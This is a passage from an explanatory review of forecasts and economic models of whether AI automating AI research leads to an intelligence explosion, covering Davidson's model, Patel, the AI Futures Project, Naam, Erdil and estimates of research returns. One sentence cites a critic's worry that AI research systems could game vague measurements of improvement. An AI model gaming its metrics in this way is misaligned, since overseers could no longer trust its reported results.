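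Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it estimates each input in several ways. Writing down the model and running the simulation lets others change the assumptions and see what follows. But Davidson agreed that the guesses about the limits of software were especially ungrounded and that a much wider range would be fair.

Prompted by another reader's comment, Davidson tested this by raising the highest allowed improvement over the brain from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁶ and rerunning the simulation. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points. The objection is therefore strongest against the estimates for the most extreme outcomes. The three-year estimate is less sensitive to the limits, but it relies heavily on the initial speed-up, and the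 evidence for that is also mostly people's guesses.

The model also treats smarter researchers as equivalent to a larger number of researchers. To convert between them, Davidson estimates how much a slightly better researcher speeds up work today and assumes that each further step in ability helps by the same proportion. Nobody has data on researchers far above the human range, so this method could overestimate or underestimate their effect.

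### The comparison with mathematics

Both of these papers start from AI that can already do all AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that such AI may be close, because AI research resembles the mathematics that AI now excels at. He had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

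In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Progress has been fastest on well-specified problems where a computer or a person can check the answer. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel responds that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

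Patel also thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, while AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody can explain why they work. A system that persistently combines known ideas and tests the results could therefore be more useful to an AI company than to a mathematician. Patel's example is the transformer, which was introduced in a 2017 paper after many researchers had already found its main component, attention, useful. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

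The comparison is weaker for checking results. A proof is either valid or not, but an AI researcher has to decide what counts as improvement. Cindy Wu, a critic of the essay, argued that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measurements that an AI system cannot game. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that pretraining already has a good measurement, which is how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Patel also suggested measuring how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements also often turn out to be useful beyond their original task. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it now produces images as well as text.

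Patel's own research makes this answer less convincing. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and trained small models on each combination. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance 12-fold, while better methods reduced it 3.7-fold. Because the models had learned from different data, Patel and Han could not fairly compare how well the models predicted a fixed set of text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, which gave noisier results. Patel's clearest example of a reliable measurement therefore did not work for improvements in data, which helped most.

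Patel points out that most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic data, which AI researchers can produce without being experts in other fields. This is a good reason to think AI researchers could automate the work, but they would still need a way to tell which data was better. The models in the study also used only about a billionth of the training compute that Davidson and Houlden assume for a fully automated researcher.

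Checking an idea also takes more compute in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, but a new training method needs an experiment, sometimes a very large one. Progress in mathematics is good evidence that AI will soon be able to improve results on a well-chosen measurement when experiments are small. It is weaker evidence that AI will be able to choose the measurement, or find improvements that appear only in large training runs.

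### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level general AI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved gradually at first. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an *automated coder* moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), although they had begun to use estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

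Forecasts changed greatly in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

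METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced them more than anything else. From it, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated date |
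|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model by Davidson, assuming a software-driven explosion | During 2027 |
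| Run the AI Futures Project's own model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of the methods use the same evidence from Anthropic, so the agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems. The February 2027 date comes from the small minority of runs in which the model had predicted the acceleration. Keeping only the runs that also had a 1.2x effect in May 2026 makes the date later. Lifland and colleagues examined why their model had been wrong but could not reach strong conclusions.

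Employees' reports are a particularly uncertain basis for a forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. A survey of OpenAI researchers about similar trade-offs implies that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast.

Even if AI, rather than extra compute, caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, that would be little evidence about the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything. Tadepalli points out that people who expect slower progress often doubt this step in particular, since it may require data from outside AI research. Patel expects breakthroughs in AI research to improve AI's other abilities too, as they have since GPT-3. But Patel admits that GPT-6, which can solve a Millennium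 Prize problem, still cannot do a video editor's job.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the November forecasts but worried that some people were going too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said he would be surprised if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028. Forecasters disagree more about what would follow. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel hosted, Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Ege Erdil, the other participant, gave it about 20%.

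## The case that neither produces an explosion

Some sceptics of an intelligence explosion still expect rapid AI progress. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects it to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. But he thinks each improvement in AI helps the next one too little for progress to run away, even if AI does all of the research. In an introduction to Naam's essay, the economist Noah Smith calls himself agnostic about an explosion and expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way.

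The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes what fast progress without an explosion might look like. Once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it as a task, they can hand it to AI. They then spend their time on the work between the tasks, which is hard to formalise but essential, so people still limit the pace of the whole process. Narayanan expects no sudden change even when AI can do 100% of the tasks in most office jobs.

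Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they ship software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode at that point. AI research could turn out differently, because a company can often measure quickly whether a new method helped. Narayanan also worries about research in general, because individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. If every researcher relies on similar AI models, their ideas may also become more alike.

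Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that coding agents should bring at least a year of rapid progress and that AI is helping to improve itself, but that this will not lead to a fast takeoff.

### Naam's argument

Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. His estimate is based on several claims about AI research, some of which have held up better than others.

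One reason to doubt an explosion is that real research is harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than Naam had expected from their coding scores. Epoch AI later tested models on its own work, and none met the standard for employees. But these results are about current systems, and the case for an explosion is about future ones. Narayanan found in his own tests that AI agents lack creativity and judgement in open-ended research, but he leaves this out of his argument because the agents might soon improve.

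Naam also argues that large increases in AI activity produce small increases in useful work. His follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If the relationship were steady, each doubling of tokens would go with about 7% more experiments. This is good evidence that token use is a poor measure of research output, but weaker evidence that output barely rose, because researchers with more help might choose better experiments, and a shortage of chips could limit how many they run.

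Another claim is that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have since found something similar: each unit of AI progress requires more research spending than the last. Naam adds that Anthropic credits more powerful AI with *maintaining* the pace of progress. AI could therefore be only making up for the rising difficulty of research, but that would still make it an important part of the research effort. Advocates can accept the rising requirements because they expect the supply of AI researchers to grow exponentially too, so the outcome depends on which grows faster.

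The claim that AI progress shows no sign of acceleration has held up worst. More than five weeks after Naam's essay appeared, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Garicano and Imas also accept that progress has sped up.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but this does not rule out Tadepalli's explanation, which is about compute for research. Even if METR is right about the cause, the speed of progress could double once and then stay constant. The finding therefore weakens one of Naam's premises without showing that an explosion is under way.

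### How far the loop falls short

Naam's conclusion depends most on the estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to produce an explosion. He illustrates this estimate with the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own calibration gives a much smaller shortfall.

By one estimate, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to an AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If each point made research 15% more productive, those points would roughly double research productivity. The next doubling of efficiency would need about twice as much research, so it would take about as long as the last. If each point raised productivity by more than 15%, progress would accelerate even with no more researchers or chips.

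Their rough estimate, from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, is that each point has added about 9% to research productivity since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency would make research only about 1.5 times as productive, so each doubling would take longer than the last. By this estimate, the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. If Naam used the same 15% threshold, his gap of 5 to 10 times would mean that each point adds only 1.5–3%.

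The true figure could well be below 9%, since engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them. But Tom Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the figure has been rising, so a loop that is too weak now may become strong enough later. In a research note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill considered several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and compute. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

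In a follow-up essay, Naam considers whether running many AI agents could make up for a weak feedback loop. He argues that agents working in parallel can solve many problems faster but add little when a problem is too hard for one of them. The gains from adding agents shrink quickly and may stop altogether. If so, millions of machine researchers would discover far less than estimates of their number suggest.

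One piece of evidence against this is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Many people attribute the solution to a large swarm of agents. This suggests that swarms can help with very hard problems, but it doesn't show how much less a smaller swarm would have achieved. Naam acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like. He also notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

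### Erdil and broad automation

Ege Erdil is a former Epoch AI researcher who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. His median date for full automation is 2040. In the debate Patel hosted, Erdil put the chance of an explosion before 2029 at about 20% and Kokotajlo put it above 50%, but they agreed that this was not a huge difference and that society needs a plan in either case.

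Erdil's forecast appears to have moved towards those of the advocates. When Patel interviewed him and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu in 2025, they expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades. If they meant roughly what Erdil now means by full automation, his forecast date is now about 15 years earlier.

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's value will come from automating work across the whole economy rather than from automating research. Research is a small part of the economy, and economies also grow by accumulating capital and making better use of existing knowledge. Research jobs also require a wide range of skills, so AI that could fully replace researchers could probably do many other jobs too, and would already have begun to change the economy. On this view, AI will transform many industries gradually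 and visibly, rather than emerging suddenly from one company's research department.

This argument is compatible with fast progress. Erdil and Barnett agreed on it but expected different timelines, which they debated on an Epoch AI podcast. It also fits well with the view that growth in computing drives progress, because companies that automate ordinary work earn money to buy more chips. But it leaves less room for an explosion driven by software alone. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Barnett, also a co-founder of Mechanize, has said that "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way of recursive self-improvement.

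So far, the order of events only weakly supports the argument. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, but METR found a large effect on research at Anthropic. If broad automation were ahead of research automation, we might expect the opposite. However, AI cannot yet fully replace researchers, so it is too early to say whether it will transform the rest of the economy first.

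Patel agrees with Erdil that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. But in a reply to his critics, Patel expects AI that is unusually good at AI research to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. The resulting systems would have the general abilities of people, even though their predecessors were good mainly at research. Forethought argues that this need not wait for the wider economy, because better software can run on chips a company already has.

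Cunningham and colleagues allow for another outcome, in which AI improves rapidly at narrow research tasks but not at the broader abilities that most jobs require. Patel's reply depends on this not happening. Past improvements have spread widely, as he says, but people chose and developed them with many uses in mind.

### Why experts read the same data differently

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts for a workshop on automating AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that those with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how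 automation works:

| Model of automation | What AI takes over | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity multiplier, explosion | An ever larger share of research, including tasks that were once bottlenecks | The boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20% to 10x, 100x and 1,000x |
| Productivity multiplier, fizzle | An ever larger share of research | The resulting discoveries are too small to keep improvements compounding, so capabilities level off |
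| Amdahl's law | Only some kinds of work, such as writing code | The work that AI cannot do limits the overall pace |
| Expanding pie | Many existing tasks, while progress keeps creating new ones | Progress may be very rapid, but people remain central |

Naam's argument is closest to the fizzle model. Narayanan's resembles the Amdahl's law model, named after the computing rule that speeding up one part of a system helps less and less as the other parts become the bottleneck.

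All four models can look alike in their early stages, with AI doing more of the work each year and research speeding up somewhat. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI that struggles to use a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic might see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while an advocate might blame poor software tools and expect rapid improvement once developers fix them. When AI takes over a larger share of research tasks, an advocate sees progress towards automating the rest. A sceptic can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so AI is only approaching the next obstacle faster.

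Each side can therefore explain away contrary evidence as temporary. If nobody has run into a serious bottleneck, there may be none, or one may exist that has not begun to matter. This is why Toner and colleagues think new data may not settle the dispute in advance, although they still want companies to publish more.

Events since the workshop partly support this. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply after METR's assessment, while Tadepalli attributed much of the same acceleration to compute. Narayanan concluded that Anthropic's own figures on research automation did not imply an explosion was near. But evidence has changed some forecasts, including Patel's.

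Predictions with dates make it harder to explain failures away. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by that year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If Erdil's predictions come true and superintelligence does not arrive in 2027, the result would count against Kokotajlo's forecast but would not rule out an explosion a few years later.

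The workshop's participants also disagreed about Patel's step from AI research to other fields. Some thought it self-evident that AI able to automate AI research would be good at many other things, while others thought it would need costly new data for each field. Toner and colleagues suggest it would help to know how much data AI needs to learn an unfamiliar task, and how often a field requires slow experiments that each depend on the result of the last.

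### Where the three views part

The first dispute is over diminishing returns. For software alone to drive an explosion, research labour must grow faster than new ideas become harder to find, with the stock of chips fixed. If it doesn't, growth in computing can still keep progress going. Naam thinks the returns are too weak for an explosion even with full automation.

AI researchers may run out of *experiment compute*, the chips on which they test their ideas. Software could still improve quickly without new chips if better thinking can replace many experiments; otherwise, the pace depends on growth in computing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far such replacement is possible, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, but two versions of their model gave conflicting answers.

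Some tasks may resist automation. Narayanan expects people to remain essential for the work that connects tasks. If so, their involvement would limit progress, and neither more chips nor more automated researchers would remove that limit. Those who expect an intelligence explosion think AI will take over this work too, making any such limit temporary.

The remaining disagreement is about how long each round of improvement takes. Even a large improvement speeds up research only after a company has trained and tested the system that contains it, and new chips take longer still. Ord shows that capabilities cannot approach infinity in a finite time unless the length of each round rapidly approaches zero, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

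## Do ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them?

If AI did all the research, better software would mean more research, but each improvement would also make the next one harder to find. Most models of a software-driven explosion represent these two effects with an equation from economics. The equation reduces the dispute over diminishing returns to one number, *r*, which researchers have tried to estimate from past AI progress.

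### The condition for acceleration

In the notation of Chan and colleagues, the equation is:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the level of software. It doubles when, for example, a company needs half as much compute to get the same result. The left-hand side, d*A*/d*t*, is how fast *A* is rising, and *E* is research labour.

The exponents describe two kinds of diminishing returns. λ (lambda) concerns researchers working at the same time. Doubling their number multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. If λ is 1, they make twice as much progress, and if λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. β (beta) concerns ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see if we divide both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate of software:

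growth rate = *E*^λ / *A*^β

With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of software divides its growth rate by 2^β. If β is 1, the growth rate halves every time software doubles. If β is 0, ideas get no harder to find, and the same researchers can keep software growing exponentially.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research labour grows in proportion to the level of software: *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Putting this into the equation gives:

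growth rate = *k*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if *r*, which is λ/β, is above 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. Eth and Davidson's toy model is the special case in which λ is 1. In that model, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, β is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58, and *r* is about 1.7.

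The weakest step is *E* = *kA*. It holds if *A* measures how efficiently software runs, but the available estimates of *r* are based on how efficiently developers train models. More efficient training gives a company a more capable model, not more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still grows in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". If doubling training efficiency raised effective research labour by only 40%, *r* would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that doubling efficiency makes today's partly automated research about 1.5 times as productive, which would put the threshold at about 1.7. The threshold could also be below 1 if a smarter system can find ideas that no number of weaker ones would.

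### Why ideas can get harder to find while progress accelerates

The economist Charles Jones introduced this type of equation in 1995 to describe productivity in the whole economy. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) looked at individual industries, products and firms, and found that research effort was rising while research productivity fell sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

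This shows that β is above 0, but not that *r* is below 1, which would be evidence against an explosion. In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues calculated β by dividing the rate at which research productivity fell by the rate at which the technology improved. Their equation has no λ, which amounts to setting it to 1, so *r* is 1/β. Chip density grew about 35% a year while research productivity fell about 7%, so β was 0.2 and *r* was 5. In the US economy as a whole, productivity grew about 1.5% a year while research productivity fell about 5%, so β was more than 3 and *r* was about 0.3.

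Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chips had much weaker diminishing returns. It fell faster because the industry kept adding researchers, who used up ideas quickly. For the same reason, *r* could be high even though, as Naam observes, AI companies need ever more resources to keep up the pace.

However, we should not apply the figure of 5 directly to automated research, because Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues point out that *r* is lower if only labour grows.

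There is also some doubt about whether the equation describes the data at all. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted a version of the equation that includes random variation to Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy. Research effort and productivity had risen together so steadily that, for estimating λ and β separately, 67 years of data were equivalent to only about three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that research effort, measured this way, had no effect on productivity, and they conclude that belief in an effect has to rest on other reasons.

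They had better data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured output using 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024, converted into computing efficiency, and input by the number of tests its developers ran each day. More testing did appear to bring faster progress, and they estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate for the best-measured case of software progress is therefore slightly below the threshold, though the true value could be above it.

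### Estimates for AI

For AI itself, Erdil and colleagues had only average rates of progress over several years. A simple way to estimate *r* from averages is to assume that software and research labour both grow exponentially. Then *E*^λ / *A*^β must stay constant, so λ times the growth rate of labour must equal β times the growth rate of software. So *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of labour.

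In computer vision, the compute needed to train a system to a given level halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. To measure labour, Erdil and colleagues used OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, to count the people who published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of this count gives an *r* of 1.45, which implies that the count doubled about every 13 months.

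Their main method was Bayesian. They started with a range of possible values for *r*, from about 0.03 to 37, and narrowed it using the same data. This gave a median of 1.44, almost identical to the simple ratio, with a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42. The interval depends on the equation being correct, which they could not test with a single average rate of progress. For Stockfish, where they had detailed data to compare methods, the simple ratio was 2.4, almost three times the estimate from their better method.

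In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the same approach to three subfields of AI, adding language models. They again used published authors to measure labour. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, and the one for language models was the highest.

| Field | Erdil and colleagues: median *r* (90% interval) | Ho and Whitfill: 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 0.73–2.09 |
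| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models | – | 1.07–3.21 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | – |
| Linear programming | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | – |

All the central estimates are above 1. Forethought relied on the 2024 figures, especially the one for computer vision, when it judged that *r* was probably above 1. But the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, include values both above 1 (acceleration) and below 1 (slowdown). Of the three AI subfields, only language models have an interval entirely above 1.

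Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of research input, based on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models grew about threefold. This puts *r* just under 1 if compute accounts for two thirds of the research input, and at about 1.3 if staff are the only input. The choice of input alone can therefore move *r* for language models from 1.9 to below the threshold. None of these estimates accounts for a shortage of experiment compute once the stock of chips stops growing, which could lower *r* much further.

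### How fast progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues work through an example using Ho and Whitfill's results. Averaged across the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly better software doubles training efficiency today. The next few take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

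4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. All later doublings combined would add less than two months to the total. The equation would reach infinity at about 19 months, so it must stop describing research well before then.

The example is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that software progress starts at today's speed. A company with millions of AI researchers would probably make faster progress as soon as they started work. Davidson and Houlden's median guess was that software progress would immediately become eight times as fast. With that speedup, the further tenfold increase in the example takes about two months instead of 17.

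Whether progress accelerates depends on the *ratio* of λ to β, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the *difference* between them. The data constrain that difference very little, because any λ and β with the same ratio fit equally well when software and labour both grow steadily. Erdil and colleagues' 90% interval for λ in computer vision runs from 0.29 to 6.0.

A λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers who work at the same time usually get in one another's way. In Stockfish, the only software case for which Erdil and colleagues had enough data to separate the two exponents, λ was 0.39. Davidson and Houlden's best guess for an equivalent quantity was 0.3. Lower values make a large difference, even if *r* stays the same:

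| λ | β | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings until growth is ten times as fast | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 8.5 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 12 | 23 months |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 1.39 | 94% | 40 | 6 years |

In the last case, software would have to improve about a trillionfold before growth became ten times as fast. That is all the improvement Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill allow before software reaches its physical limits. An *r* above 1 is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion. If λ is low, progress would accelerate so gradually that most of any dramatic speed-up would have to come from the initial jump in the number of researchers.

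### Errors in counting researchers and progress

The estimates of *r* are close to the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of labour, so an error in either rate changes the result. The number of published authors is only a rough measure of labour. For example, language models use residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, but a count of authors who write about language leaves out the people who developed them.

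Leaving some researchers out of the count doesn't bias the estimate of *r* if their numbers grow at the same rate as those of the researchers counted. But a narrow new field usually grows faster than the wider field around it because it starts small, so counting only the narrow field would overstate the growth of labour and make *r* too low. The same would happen if newcomers were less productive than the field's pioneers. If most of the important work happens inside AI companies, whose staff have grown very quickly, counting authors may instead understate the growth of labour and make *r* too high.

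Most estimates of progress also cover only the first stage of training and omit later improvements, such as fine-tuning and tools that help a model act as an agent. Including these would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, which would hide any acceleration. They think models trained to reason step by step may have marked a speed-up, and accounting for it would raise *r* too.

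Their largest doubt is whether the equation would still hold once research is automated. Economists developed it for an economy where the number of researchers and their output grow by a few percent a year. A company that automated its research could multiply its research workforce many times over within a few years, which is far faster than any growth in the data.

### Gains that depend on compute

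The bias that matters most for a software-driven explosion makes estimates of *r* too high. Compute grew quickly throughout the period they cover, so some gains attributed to researchers may have appeared only because training runs kept getting larger.

An earlier analysis found that training language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period to measure how much compute each one saved. Together, the innovations made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding other people's estimates for improvements the team did not test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76 times.

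They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the savings grew. Most did not, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network that developers used for language before 2017, grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold within their experiments. Extrapolating to the much larger training runs of 2023, they estimated an advantage of 352-fold.

By their calculations, the other gain that grew with scale came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which was worth 3.7-fold by 2023. The total gain, including improvements that helped equally at every scale, was about 3,360-fold. The two gains that grew with scale made up 88% of that total, measured in logarithms.

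The measured rate of software progress depends on the starting point for the comparison. Suppose a company trains the same kind of transformer every year with more compute and no new ideas. Its efficiency appears to grow about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale, but does not grow at all compared with an ordinary transformer. An estimate of *r* based on the first comparison would count growth in compute as a return on research.

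Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* roughly estimates the size of the correction, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have improved only 155-fold if every run had used 10¹⁸ operations. It would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Applying the same correction to Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models would lower *r* from 1.9 to about 1.0, the threshold. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the transformer.

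The correction is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way from their largest transformer, which had 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers have spent years learning how to train large transformers but not large LSTMs, so tuning LSTMs better might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data, which Patel and Han later found to be the larger source of progress. The bias would also be smaller if companies measure progress every few months, as Davidson says they probably do. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the role of scale. They assumed that "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token, are twice as efficient at every scale, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain was larger and grew with compute.

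Forethought also describes how dependence on scale could make an explosion more likely. Larger training runs may reveal improvements that nobody could have noticed in smaller ones. If companies had greatly expanded their compute by the time AI took over research, the AI researchers might find many such improvements even if the stock of chips then stopped growing. This possibility is a good reason to be less sure that past returns will continue, but not to conclude that future returns will be higher.

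### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data and theory, so they propose experiments. One kind would separate the effect of better training data from that of better algorithms. They would consider an intelligence explosion less likely if most software progress came from data. Patel and Han later found that it did in small models, though Patel expects AI researchers to be able to produce better data too.

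Another experiment would randomly assign researchers different amounts of compute and compare how much they improved their algorithms. This would address the main weakness of the historical data, which is that labour and compute grew together. If researchers with small compute budgets found nearly as many improvements as those with large ones, a fixed stock of chips would limit algorithmic progress less.

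Ho and Whitfill also want to know how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments begin to answer this, but only at scales far below that of current models. Testing a method at the scale of current models takes as much compute as training a leading model, so very few organisations could do it.

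## Can more research effort make up for a shortage of computing?

Researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method works without running experiments, which require computing power. If AI took over the research while the number of chips stayed fixed, a company could have millions of AI researchers competing for the computers that a few thousand people share now.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson expects better thinking to replace a large share of experiments, but he also sets out the sceptical case. On that view, researchers who are short of compute can save some, for example by stopping failing experiments early, but such savings eventually run out. Each improvement also takes more experiments than the last, because ideas get harder to find. Once a company had made its experiments as efficient as possible,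 progress would slow down however many researchers it added.

### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a *constant elasticity of substitution*. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour and *Y* is the speed of software progress, each scaled to equal 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, the inputs are *substitutes*, and enough labour can produce any speed of progress on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, they are *complements*, and a fixed stock of chips limits the speed however much labour is added.

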